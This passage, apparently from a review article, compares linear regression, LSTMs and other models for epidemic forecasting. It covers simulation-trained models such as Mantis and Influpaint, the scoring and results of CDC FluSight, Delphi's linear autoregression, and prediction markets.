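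A pooled model also needs a target on the same scale in every country, such as the daily growth factor, which can be 1.1 in both Iceland and India. This does not remove differences in testing and reporting.

Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, show that a pooled model can fail in an unusual place. Their model, Influpaint, learns how flu activity moves together across all the American states. When they hid Florida's early 2023–24 season and had the model reconstruct it from later weeks, the reconstruction was far too low, because Florida's early flu activity had been exceptionally high compared with its neighbors'. Yet the model produced plausible curves for North Carolina and Illinois when all of those states' data was hidden.

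Forecasters can pool data across sources and diseases as well as places. Beesley, Murph and colleagues (2026) write in *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications* that recent top-performing models combine several reporting systems for the same disease.

### Building in what epidemiologists know

Miikkulainen and colleagues built their LSTM around the effect of restrictions such as school closures. It forecasts the growth factor, after an adjustment for immunity, as

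$$\hat R_n = \big(1-g(\mathbf{A}_n)\big)\,h(\mathbf{r}_n) ,$$

where $\mathbf{A}_n$ holds the strictness of eight kinds of restriction over the past 21 days and $\mathbf{r}_n$ holds the growth factors over the same period. Two LSTMs of 32 units each calculate $g$ and $h$. The output of $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so restrictions can slow the spread but never speed it up. If $h$ is 1.10 and $g$ is 0.15, the growth factor is 0.935 and cases fall.

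The researchers also required that a stricter policy never have a smaller effect. They enforced this by replacing every weight in $g$, except the constant in its last layer, with its absolute value after each training step. Without this rule, a network could learn that stricter policies have smaller effects, since governments often tightened restrictions while cases were rising.

The two LSTMs have about 9,700 weights in total. These are the results for May 7–20, 2020, in the 20 countries with the most cases:

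| Model | Error in 14-day total, as a share of the true total | Sum of errors in cases | Mean rank (0 is best, 4 is worst) | Error in next-day growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained LSTM | 0.42 | 154,194 | 1.46 | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 176,070 | 1.63 | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 280,731 | 1.76 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 221,308 | 1.98 | 0.512 |
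| MLP | 2.47 | 1,089,126 | 3.19 | 0.769 |

Over two weeks, the constrained LSTM beat linear regression, the best of the standard models. Its error was a third lower as a share of the true total, but only 12% lower in cases, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. The mean ranks were also close, so linear regression did almost as well in a typical country. The LSTM's advantage probably came from avoiding large relative errors in a few countries.

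The comparison did not include an unconstrained LSTM, so it can't show how much the constraints contributed. The LSTM was also trained to minimize absolute errors, which made it less sensitive to outliers than ordinary linear regression. A linear model can also guarantee that stricter rules never raise the forecast if it predicts the log of the growth factor and its weights on restrictions are limited to zero or below. Miikkulainen and colleagues did not try such a model.

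Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *EINNs*, built a whole mechanistic model into epidemiologically informed neural networks, or EINNs. For COVID-19 its groups are people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered or dead. The number of infectious people, for example, changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \alpha_t E - \gamma_t I - \mu_t I ,$$

where $E$ is the number exposed, and $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the rates at which people become infectious, recover and die. The method has three steps:

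1. A small network receives only the date and estimates the size of every group. Training penalizes it for missing the reported deaths and for breaking the equations.
2. A recurrent network receives 13 signals, such as mobility, symptom surveys and hospital admissions. It learns to match the reported deaths, the first network's group sizes and the rates of change in the equations.
3. The recurrent network alone makes the forecasts.

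Rodríguez and colleagues forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States and 47 of its states from September 2020 to March 2021, and ILI in ten regions from December 2017 to May 2018. The table gives the RMSE divided by the average true value, and the correlation between the forecast and true curves over the eight weeks:

| Model | COVID-19, weeks 1–4 | COVID-19, weeks 5–8 | COVID-19 correlation | Flu, weeks 1–4 | Flu, weeks 5–8 | Flu correlation |
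|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EINN | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Recurrent network alone | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.19 | −0.03 |
| Mechanistic model alone | 2.35 | 7.14 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Persistence | 0.80 | 0.93 | – | 0.74 | 1.15 | – |
| Linear autoregression | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.88 | −0.19 |
| Lasso with all signals | 0.87 | 0.89 | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.82 |

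The recurrent network alone was less accurate than a persistence forecast on COVID-19, and adding equations from a mechanistic model halved its error over the first four weeks. The mechanistic model forecast deaths very poorly by itself, but it still helped the network, probably because the equations rule out implausible curves even when their parameters are wrong.

The gains over linear models are uneven. For COVID-19 forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the EINN's error was 31% below that of the autoregression. For flu it was only 5% lower, and at five to eight weeks ahead both linear models had a lower RMSE than the EINN. The EINN's average error was still smaller in those longer flu forecasts, so a few large errors must have raised its RMSE. It also followed the direction of the flu season, while the lasso tended to forecast a fall before a rise and a rise before a fall. A hospital deciding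 whether to add beds might reasonably prefer the EINN despite its higher RMSE. Rodríguez and colleagues did not repeat their runs, which they say would have taken a great deal of computation, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A linear regression could take the mechanistic model's forecast as an extra input. Rodríguez and colleagues tested a neural version, in which a network combines the recurrent and mechanistic forecasts. Over the first four weeks, the combined network had a lower error than the recurrent network alone for COVID-19 (0.91 versus 1.09) but a higher error for flu (0.89 versus 0.72).

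### Training on simulated epidemics

Simulations can supply the training data that a short series lacks. For TDEFSI, Wang and colleagues estimated how contagious flu was in past seasons in a state and its neighbors, and how many people had it when each season began. They drew values from the range of these estimates and ran 1,000 simulations for each state of flu spreading from person to person in a synthetic population. The LSTM trained on 800 of these simulated seasons, or 41,600 weeks, compared with 251 weeks of real training data. It then used real counts of influenza-like illness (ILI) as inputs for its forecasts.

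This much data let them use a large network, with about 265,000 weights in its LSTM layers. The table gives the RMSE in cases over the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. SARIMA is ARIMA with seasonal terms, so it is a linear model:

| Model | Virginia, 1 week | Virginia, 5 weeks | New Jersey, 1 week | New Jersey, 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on simulations | 1,000 | 2,544 | 174 | 757 |
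| LSTM trained on real data | 1,083 | 2,438 | 240 | 1,070 |
| SARIMA | 824 | 2,682 | 218 | 1,050 |
| The simulator itself, fitted to real data | 1,300 | 4,284 | 238 | 871 |

In New Jersey, training on simulations cut the LSTM's error by more than a quarter at both horizons, to well below SARIMA's. In Virginia it made little difference, and SARIMA was best one week ahead. SARIMA also had a lower percentage error than the LSTM one week ahead in both states. Wang and colleagues suggest that Virginia's test seasons resembled earlier ones, while New Jersey's were much higher than any in its record. If so, simulations help most when the record contains no similar season, but two states are too few to establish this.

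The simulations also supplied information on how flu divides among a state's counties, which no regression on state totals could learn. The other statistical methods had to multiply the state forecast by each county's share of the population. In New Jersey's counties, TDEFSI had an average RMSE of 46 cases five weeks ahead, compared with 68 for SARIMA. One week ahead, SARIMA was better, with an average of 31 compared with 35 for TDEFSI.

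Influpaint gives a direct test of how much simulation to use. It is a diffusion model, not a recurrent network. Lemaitre and Lessler turned each flu season into an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and trained the model to turn random noise into such images step by step. For a forecast, the model keeps the observed weeks fixed and fills in the rest. The score below measures both accuracy and the width of the forecast intervals, and lower is better:

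| Training data | Distinct seasons | Score over 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% surveillance, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 | – |
| 70% surveillance, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 | 9% worse |
| Surveillance only | 20 | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 | 12% worse |

Training on 20 real seasons gave better forecasts than training on 1,240 simulated ones, but a mixture with 30% real seasons was better than either. To reach 30%, Lemaitre and Lessler repeated the real seasons, about 27 times each if every simulated season appeared once. They compared the mixtures on the same two seasons they used to report the model's accuracy, so selection may have slightly inflated the best mixture's result.

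They also tried enlarging the training set by shifting seasons in time, rescaling them and adding random variation to the counts, but this generally made the forecasts worse. Distorted copies of old seasons add little information about how flu behaves, and a model can learn patterns from them that never occur in real seasons.

In live use, Influpaint ranked near the bottom of the US flu forecasting challenge in 2023–24. A year later, an improved version had the smallest average error of 36 models. Its prediction intervals were still much too narrow, and those meant to contain half of the true values contained only 15%.

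In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, deep learning models forecast COVID-19 cases after training only on data available before 2020. Models trained on synthetic outbreaks beat those trained on real records of other diseases, and models trained on both were again best. This is compatible with the Influpaint result, because Influpaint's real seasons came from the disease it had to forecast, whereas nobody had real records of COVID-19 before 2020.

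### How does a pretrained model forecast a new outbreak?

An ordinary LSTM learns about an outbreak by fitting its weights to that outbreak's counts. A pretrained foundation model has already learned its weights from other series and takes the new outbreak's counts as input. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* calls a model's performance without further training "zero-shot performance". Fine-tuning adjusts the weights with a limited amount of data from the new task.

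During pretraining, the model repeatedly sees the beginning of a series and forecasts what comes next. It can't know in advance what kind of series it will get, so it has to judge from the beginning. If $k$ stands for the possible kinds of outbreak, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\hat y = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{counts so far})\; \mathbb{E}[y \mid k, \text{counts so far}] .$$

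Suppose the latest weekly counts are 100, 110 and 121. If 70% of the training outbreaks that began this way grew to 133 the next week and the other 30% stayed at 121, the best forecast is 0.7 × 133 + 0.3 × 121 ≈ 129. A large enough network can approximate this calculation without changing its weights. The new record only has to be long enough to show which known kinds of outbreak it resembles, which may take only a few weeks.

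Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model, *Mantis*, entirely on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks. The simulator covers diseases that spread between people, through insects or through the environment. It varies the length of infection and immunity, changes the transmission rate at random dates to create new waves, and imitates underreporting and delays. Mantis combines convolutional and transformer layers, takes up to 112 weeks of history and forecasts a range of possible values.

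These are its average misses, and those of models that the researchers refitted as each new observation arrived, divided by the average miss of persistence:

| Series | Mantis | LSTM | SARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | 0.65 | 1.37 | 1.08 | – |
| Flu admissions, local | 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Dengue, Brazil | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Smallpox, United States | 0.83 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
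| ILI | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Scarlet fever, United States | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Hepatitis B, United States | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Mantis beat persistence on all seven series, while the LSTM did worse than persistence on five. On COVID-19 deaths, Mantis, using data as they stood at the time, matched the ensemble of expert forecasts published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (0.66). The LSTM did best only on hepatitis B, where cases fluctuate around a fairly stable level.

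Training a small recurrent network on simulated data was not enough to make it forecast well. Dudley and colleagues trained an LSTM with about a two-hundredth of Mantis's parameters on the same simulations, and its error on COVID-19 deaths was 89% higher than Mantis's. If this test matches the one in the table, the LSTM's score was about 1.23, still worse than persistence and only slightly better than the 1.37 of the LSTM trained on real data. When they trained the full Mantis network on real COVID-19 data alone, its error rose by 262%, to a score of about 2.35 on the same assumption. The large network was therefore the worst choice without simulations and the best with them, as one would expect if variance was its main problem. The small LSTM also had a different design, so its size may not be the only reason it did worse than Mantis.

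A simulator reflects its builders' knowledge, including their hindsight. Dudley and colleagues designed theirs to include COVID-like pandemics, which a forecaster in early 2020 could not have done with the same confidence. The test restricted to pre-2020 data suggests that simulations would have helped anyway. A simulator's gaps also matter. Mantis accurately forecast the height of a 2004 dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas but placed the surge 18 weeks too early, which the researchers attribute to missing information such as related health data. Even so, health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, according to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated dataset behind it.

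Linear regression would probably gain less from the same simulations. Its variance is already low when it uses only a few lags, and more training data can't remove its bias. A one-lag regression trained on an equal mix of outbreaks growing by 10% and by 50% a week would learn a weight of about 1.3, which is wrong for both. Mantis can distinguish the two from its input and forecast each differently. A forecaster could still take a regression's starting weights from simulations and adjust them using the new outbreak's data, as in partial pooling. Dudley and colleagues did not test a linear model trained this way, so their results don't show how much it would narrow Mantis's lead.

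## Do simple models hold up in live public-health forecasting?

Researchers have made most comparisons so far after the outcomes were known. Live forecasting is a stricter test because teams submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, so they can't tune their models on the test weeks or use counts that hospitals corrected later. The longest live record comes from FluSight, a flu forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run every season since 2013–14, except for one during the pandemic. Many entries have done worse than repeating last week's count. A blend of linear autoregressions and seasonal averages came close to the top in 2024–25, but more elaborate models won in 2023–24 and 2025–26.

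### How a forecast hub works

FluSight is a forecast hub. Schienle (2026) describes hubs as a standard format in which teams submit time-stamped predictions and the organizers compare them and combine them into an ensemble (*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*).

Ray and colleagues describe FluSight's weekly routine in 2023–24. New hospital admission figures came out around noon each Wednesday, covering the weeks through the previous Saturday. Teams fitted their models to those figures and submitted forecasts the same day. On January 10, 2024, for example, the latest count was for the week ending January 6, and the forecasts covered the four weeks ending January 13 through February 3. The CDC formed its own ensemble from the median of the forecasts. It also made a persistence baseline, which projected the latest weekly count forward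 with a range based on past noise.

Each forecast consists of 23 numbers, which are the median and the two ends of 11 prediction intervals. The CDC grades them with the weighted interval score (WIS). *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) explains its building block, the interval score, as a reward for narrow intervals plus a penalty when the truth falls outside. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true count $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

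$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0) .$$

With $K$ intervals and a median forecast of $m$,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts with the same median of 100 admissions, using two intervals instead of eleven:

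| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 102 people are admitted | WIS if 120 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90–115 | 70–150 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Narrow | 97–103 | 90–110 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Single number | 100–100 | 100–100 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

With 120 admissions, the wide forecast scores 9.3. Its median is off by 20, which contributes 10. The 50% interval is 25 wide and misses by 5, so its score is 25 + 4 × 5 = 45, and it contributes a quarter of that, 11.25. The 95% interval is 80 wide and contains 120, so it contributes 80 × 0.025 = 2. These contributions add up to 23.25, which is divided by 2.5 to give 9.3.

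When a forecast is a single number, its weighted interval score (WIS) equals its absolute error. A linear regression that produces only single-number forecasts would therefore score worse than an equally accurate one with sensible intervals. The 2020 comparisons of linear regression with LSTMs scored only single-number forecasts, so they don't show which model would produce better intervals.

Large states would dominate an average of these scores, because their misses involve more people. *CDC's FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* therefore took logs of the counts before scoring, so that forecasting 110 when the true count is 100 is penalized about as much as forecasting 11,000 when it is 10,000. It then divided each model's typical score by the baseline's to get a relative WIS, which is below 1 if the model beat persistence. The choice of scale and averaging can change the ranking. In 2024–25,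 Lemaitre and Lessler's diffusion model, Influpaint, ranked first of 36 by average WIS on admission counts but 11th by relative WIS.

### How many entries beat last week's count?

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 of the 53 models from which 34 teams submitted forecasts, excluding those that submitted less than 75% of the requested forecasts. Only 12 of the 39 beat the baseline, which repeats last week's count, in every jurisdiction. The CDC's ensemble was among the 12 and ranked 7th overall.

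Forecasts got worse when admissions changed quickly. Admissions began to climb in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. Even the ensemble's 95% intervals missed the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. Two years earlier, the ensemble's 50% intervals missed the November rise and the January decline, and intervals across all the models failed most often in the peak week.

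The record for earlier seasons comes partly from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024):

| Season | Models evaluated | Models that beat the baseline | Rank of the CDC's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |
| 2023–24 | 28 | All but 9 | 2nd |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 12, in every jurisdiction | 7th |

The last row uses a harder criterion than the others, so it doesn't show that models got worse.

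The 2021–22 flu season comes closest to a test on a short record. Hospitals had only begun reporting flu admissions to the national system in 2020, and there had been very little flu since then, so the teams had almost no useful history of the series they were forecasting. The teams were experienced and could use any methods and extra data they liked, but 17 of the 23 models failed to beat persistence, which repeats the last observed value. Some of that may be due to the season itself, because flu activity stayed low and persistence is hard to beat when counts barely move.

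### The winners of 2023–24 and 2025–26

In 2023–24, Flusion was the only model that beat the CDC's ensemble. Ray and colleagues built it by averaging the forecasts of three models. Two use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, as XGBoost does, and the third is a Bayesian linear autoregression.

Because the hospital record was short, the researchers also trained the tree models on two older series. One was the rate of flu admissions at a selected group of hospitals. The other was an estimate of the share of doctor visits due to flu, calculated by multiplying the share of patients with flu-like symptoms by the share of laboratory tests that came back positive. They used only past seasons of these series and left out the pandemic years. They trained the linear model on hospital admissions alone, and trained all three models on data from many places at once.

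Ray and colleagues then refitted Flusion with parts removed, and traced most of its success to a tree model trained on all the series and places together. Flusion's win is therefore evidence for a flexible model trained on far more data than the target series contained. It does not show that such a model beats linear regression on equal terms, because the linear component was not trained on the two older series.

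Google's entry came first in 2025–26. Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the CDC published its evaluation. CDC (2026) lists the model as Google_SAI-FluEns, in a field that also included Flusion, Influpaint and Carnegie Mellon's entry. It is an ensemble of forecasting programs written by a large language model. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system writes a program, scores its forecasts, and uses the results to write better versions, branching out from one program to many. The resulting programs used a variety of methods.

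A search like this could easily overfit because it tries many programs and keeps those with the best scores on past data. Tuning for 300 rounds per country inflated the scores of Pal and colleagues' LSTMs in the same way. A program may also score well without forecasting well, but Martinson and colleagues report that scoring on a log scale prevented this. The method doesn't always produce a good model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) shows nine machine-written models that did worse than the COVID-19 hub's baseline in a retrospective test.

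The live season is much stronger evidence than that retrospective test, because neither the search nor the language model could have had access to the outcomes. Google Research (2026) reports that the team submitted forecasts every week from November 2025, for every state and up to four weeks ahead. Martinson and colleagues report that the ensemble matched or beat the CDC hubs' own ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), including when there was little RSV data to start from. Before the CDC published its evaluation, Google had cited public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 run by Nicholas Reich, a consultant on the project and coauthor of the paper. The CDC's ranking doesn't depend on those leaderboards.

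None of this helps much in choosing between linear regression and an LSTM. An ensemble of different methods can win even if none of its members would win alone, and a system that can write and test many models has an advantage over a team that maintains one by hand.

### A linear model near the top

Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, filed forecasts under the name CMU-TimeSeries that relied heavily on linear autoregression. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, explain that they dropped the first two seasons of hospital data as abnormal, which left two for training. Their most useful model had four inputs. In outline, its forecast for $h$ weeks ahead is

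$$\hat x_{t+h} = w_1x_t + w_2x_{t-1} + v_1y_t + v_2y_{t-1} ,$$

where $x$ is hospital admissions for the disease and $y$ is emergency department visits for it, in the latest week and the week before. Of the outside signals the researchers tried, emergency visits helped most, ahead of Google searches for symptoms and measurements of virus in wastewater. Adding more lags made little difference.

The choice of training rows made a large difference. To forecast in early January, the model was trained only on weeks within about a month of that date in each season. A single set of weights then only has to describe one part of the season, when flu usually behaves in a similar way. This gives a linear rule some of the flexibility that a network would have to learn. A second version left out the emergency visits and added rows from the same two older flu series that Flusion used. It took fourth roots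 of all the series and put them on a common scale.

The filed forecasts blended these autoregressions with a simpler model, itself a mix of a straight line through the last four weeks and the usual level for the time of year. The straight line counted for most at short range, and the seasonal level took over further ahead. Delphi reports these average scores from public evaluation dashboards for 2024–25:

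| Model | Flu, average WIS | COVID-19, average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual entry | 128.6 (PSI-PROF) | 37.8 (UMass-ar6_pooled) |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 139.7 | 44.8 |
| Hub ensemble | 140.8 | 35.2 |

For flu, the Carnegie Mellon entry was 1% better than the ensemble and about 9% worse than the best individual model. These figures must cover a different set of forecasts from Lemaitre and Lessler's ranking, which had Influpaint first that season. Delphi warns that scores vary so much between places and weeks that their standard deviation often exceeds their average, so the 1% difference from the ensemble is best read as a tie.

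In COVID-19 forecasting, CMU-TimeSeries did 27% worse than the ensemble. Much of the gap came from the first weeks, when it relied on the seasonal level and the winter wave started later than in previous years. The best individual entry, UMass-ar6_pooled, ranked second to the ensemble. Its name suggests an autoregression with six lags and one set of weights for all places. If so, an ordinary linear model beat every other team's entry in live COVID-19 forecasting that season, though there were far fewer entries than for flu.

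When Delphi scored its own component models after the season, the four-input autoregression beat the COVID-19 ensemble on every measure. This is weaker evidence than the live scores because the group didn't use the model in its submitted COVID-19 forecasts until late January, and picked it out afterwards as the best of several.

The straight line through the last four weeks did badly by itself. Delphi calls it "generally right, but catastrophically wrong when it's off". The straight line, the persistence baseline and the purely seasonal forecasts all scored appreciably worse than most other models. The autoregressions predicted the flu season's downturn far too early. The 2024–25 season was the worst in 15 years, so weights learned from two milder seasons probably pulled the forecasts down too soon. The blend had this problem less severely than the autoregressions alone, and good models from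 other teams had it too.

For flu, better data would have helped more than a better model. When Delphi reran the four-input flu model with the corrected admissions figures instead of those available at the time, the model's score improved by about 20%, more than twice the gap between CMU-TimeSeries and the season's best entry. For COVID-19, the corrected figures made no significant difference.

The forecasts also relied partly on human judgment. Shemetov and Weber changed the flu blend three times between late November and mid-January, adding the autoregressions as they became ready, and used different weights for different states. CMU-TimeSeries therefore shows what skilled forecasters can do with mostly linear tools, and an automatic regression left unchanged all winter might have scored better or worse.

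### Germany, Europe and the betting markets

The German hub that Schienle describes ran eight models in 2024–25 to forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Most models beat simple benchmarks. When the evaluation included separate forecasts for each age group, most differences from persistence were statistically significant. But many models forecast curves that were too flat and turned too early. For hospital admissions, for example, they turned in late January instead of mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models.

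Researchers had tested the idea on past data before the hub opened. *Integrating Nowcasts into an Ensemble of Data-Driven Forecasting Models for SARI Hospitalizations* estimates how many recent admissions hospitals have yet to report, then combines a time-series model, gradient boosting and a neural network. The combination had the best average performance but did poorly on an unusual double peak.

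Results from RespiCast, the wider European hub, are more favorable to ensembles. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) found that, over two winters and 26 countries, the ensemble beat persistence and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds. The ensemble's prediction intervals tended to be too narrow.

A simple model forecast measles better than a prediction market in early 2026. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if, say, the number of measles cases passes a given level by the end of the month. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) compared Polymarket prices from January to April 2026 with forecasts from an automatically fitted ARIMA model. ARIMA scored better in every month, and its average log score, which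 penalizes giving the true outcome a low probability, was about 34% better. The model used only past case counts, while traders could also use the news, local knowledge and any published forecast.

For flu, the title goes beyond what was tested, because the study compared market prices with FluSight's models and not with a simple baseline. Across 16 weekly markets, the prices ranked at about the 17th percentile of FluSight entries. When Dudley and Magdaleno combined the prices with the CDC's ensemble, the best mix gave the prices no weight on two of three scores and improved the ensemble's score by less than 1% on the third.

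They argue that their test favored the markets because prices kept updating after FluSight's teams had submitted their forecasts. But they averaged each market's score over its whole life, which may include days before the teams submitted, when traders knew less. The markets were also tiny, with $15,000 to $25,000 traded in an average week. In the first flu market, traders put almost 8% of the probability on the cumulative total falling below its latest value, which could happen only if earlier counts were corrected. The measles result favors a linear time-series model, but only against a small crowd over four months.

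### How far do these results bear on linear regression and LSTMs?

The broadest comparison of model types, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), covers ten FluSight seasons. Statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning models in the six seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20, when teams forecast influenza-like illness (ILI). In the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when teams forecast hospitalizations, no type was consistently better.

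If record length were decisive, machine learning should have fared better against simple models on ILI, which had many years of records, than on the new hospital series. Machine-learning teams may have caught up on the hospital series because they had better methods by then, or because they trained on many places and several series at once, as the Flusion team did. There may also be too few hospital seasons to show a difference.

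The categories are too loose to separate linear regression from LSTMs. In its 2023–24 evaluation, the CDC sorted models by keywords in their descriptions. Models described with "LSTM", "random forest" or "Bayesian" counted as artificial intelligence or machine learning, while those described with "regression" or "ARIMA" counted as statistical. A model could belong to several categories, so a Bayesian linear regression would count as both. Hines and colleagues may have sorted the models differently, but an average over all machine-learning entries would still mix LSTMs with tree models.

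Teams also differ in experience. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast better, with a statistically significant link in four seasons. An experienced team using regression may beat a new team using an LSTM for reasons that have little to do with either model. Teams also choose their own inputs, and access to emergency department data can matter more than the choice between linear regression and an LSTM.

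The live results show that a linear autoregression with well-chosen inputs can compete with the best available forecasts of a familiar disease, and that many models more complicated than this fail to beat persistence in live forecasting. They can't show that linear regression beats an LSTM, because none of the leading entries described here is a plain LSTM. Flusion consists mostly of decision trees, Influpaint is a diffusion model, and Google's ensemble mixes methods.

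Even these short records are much richer than the first weeks of an epidemic. Delphi's autoregression has about 850 training rows, from two earlier seasons, 53 places and a window of eight weeks, to fit a handful of weights. The rows overlap and neighboring states rise and fall together, but they include growth, peaks and decline. The Iranian regression had 37 rows from a single rising outbreak. A forecaster facing a new disease has no earlier seasons to learn from, so they could not train on weeks from the same time of year, the choice that helped Delphi most.
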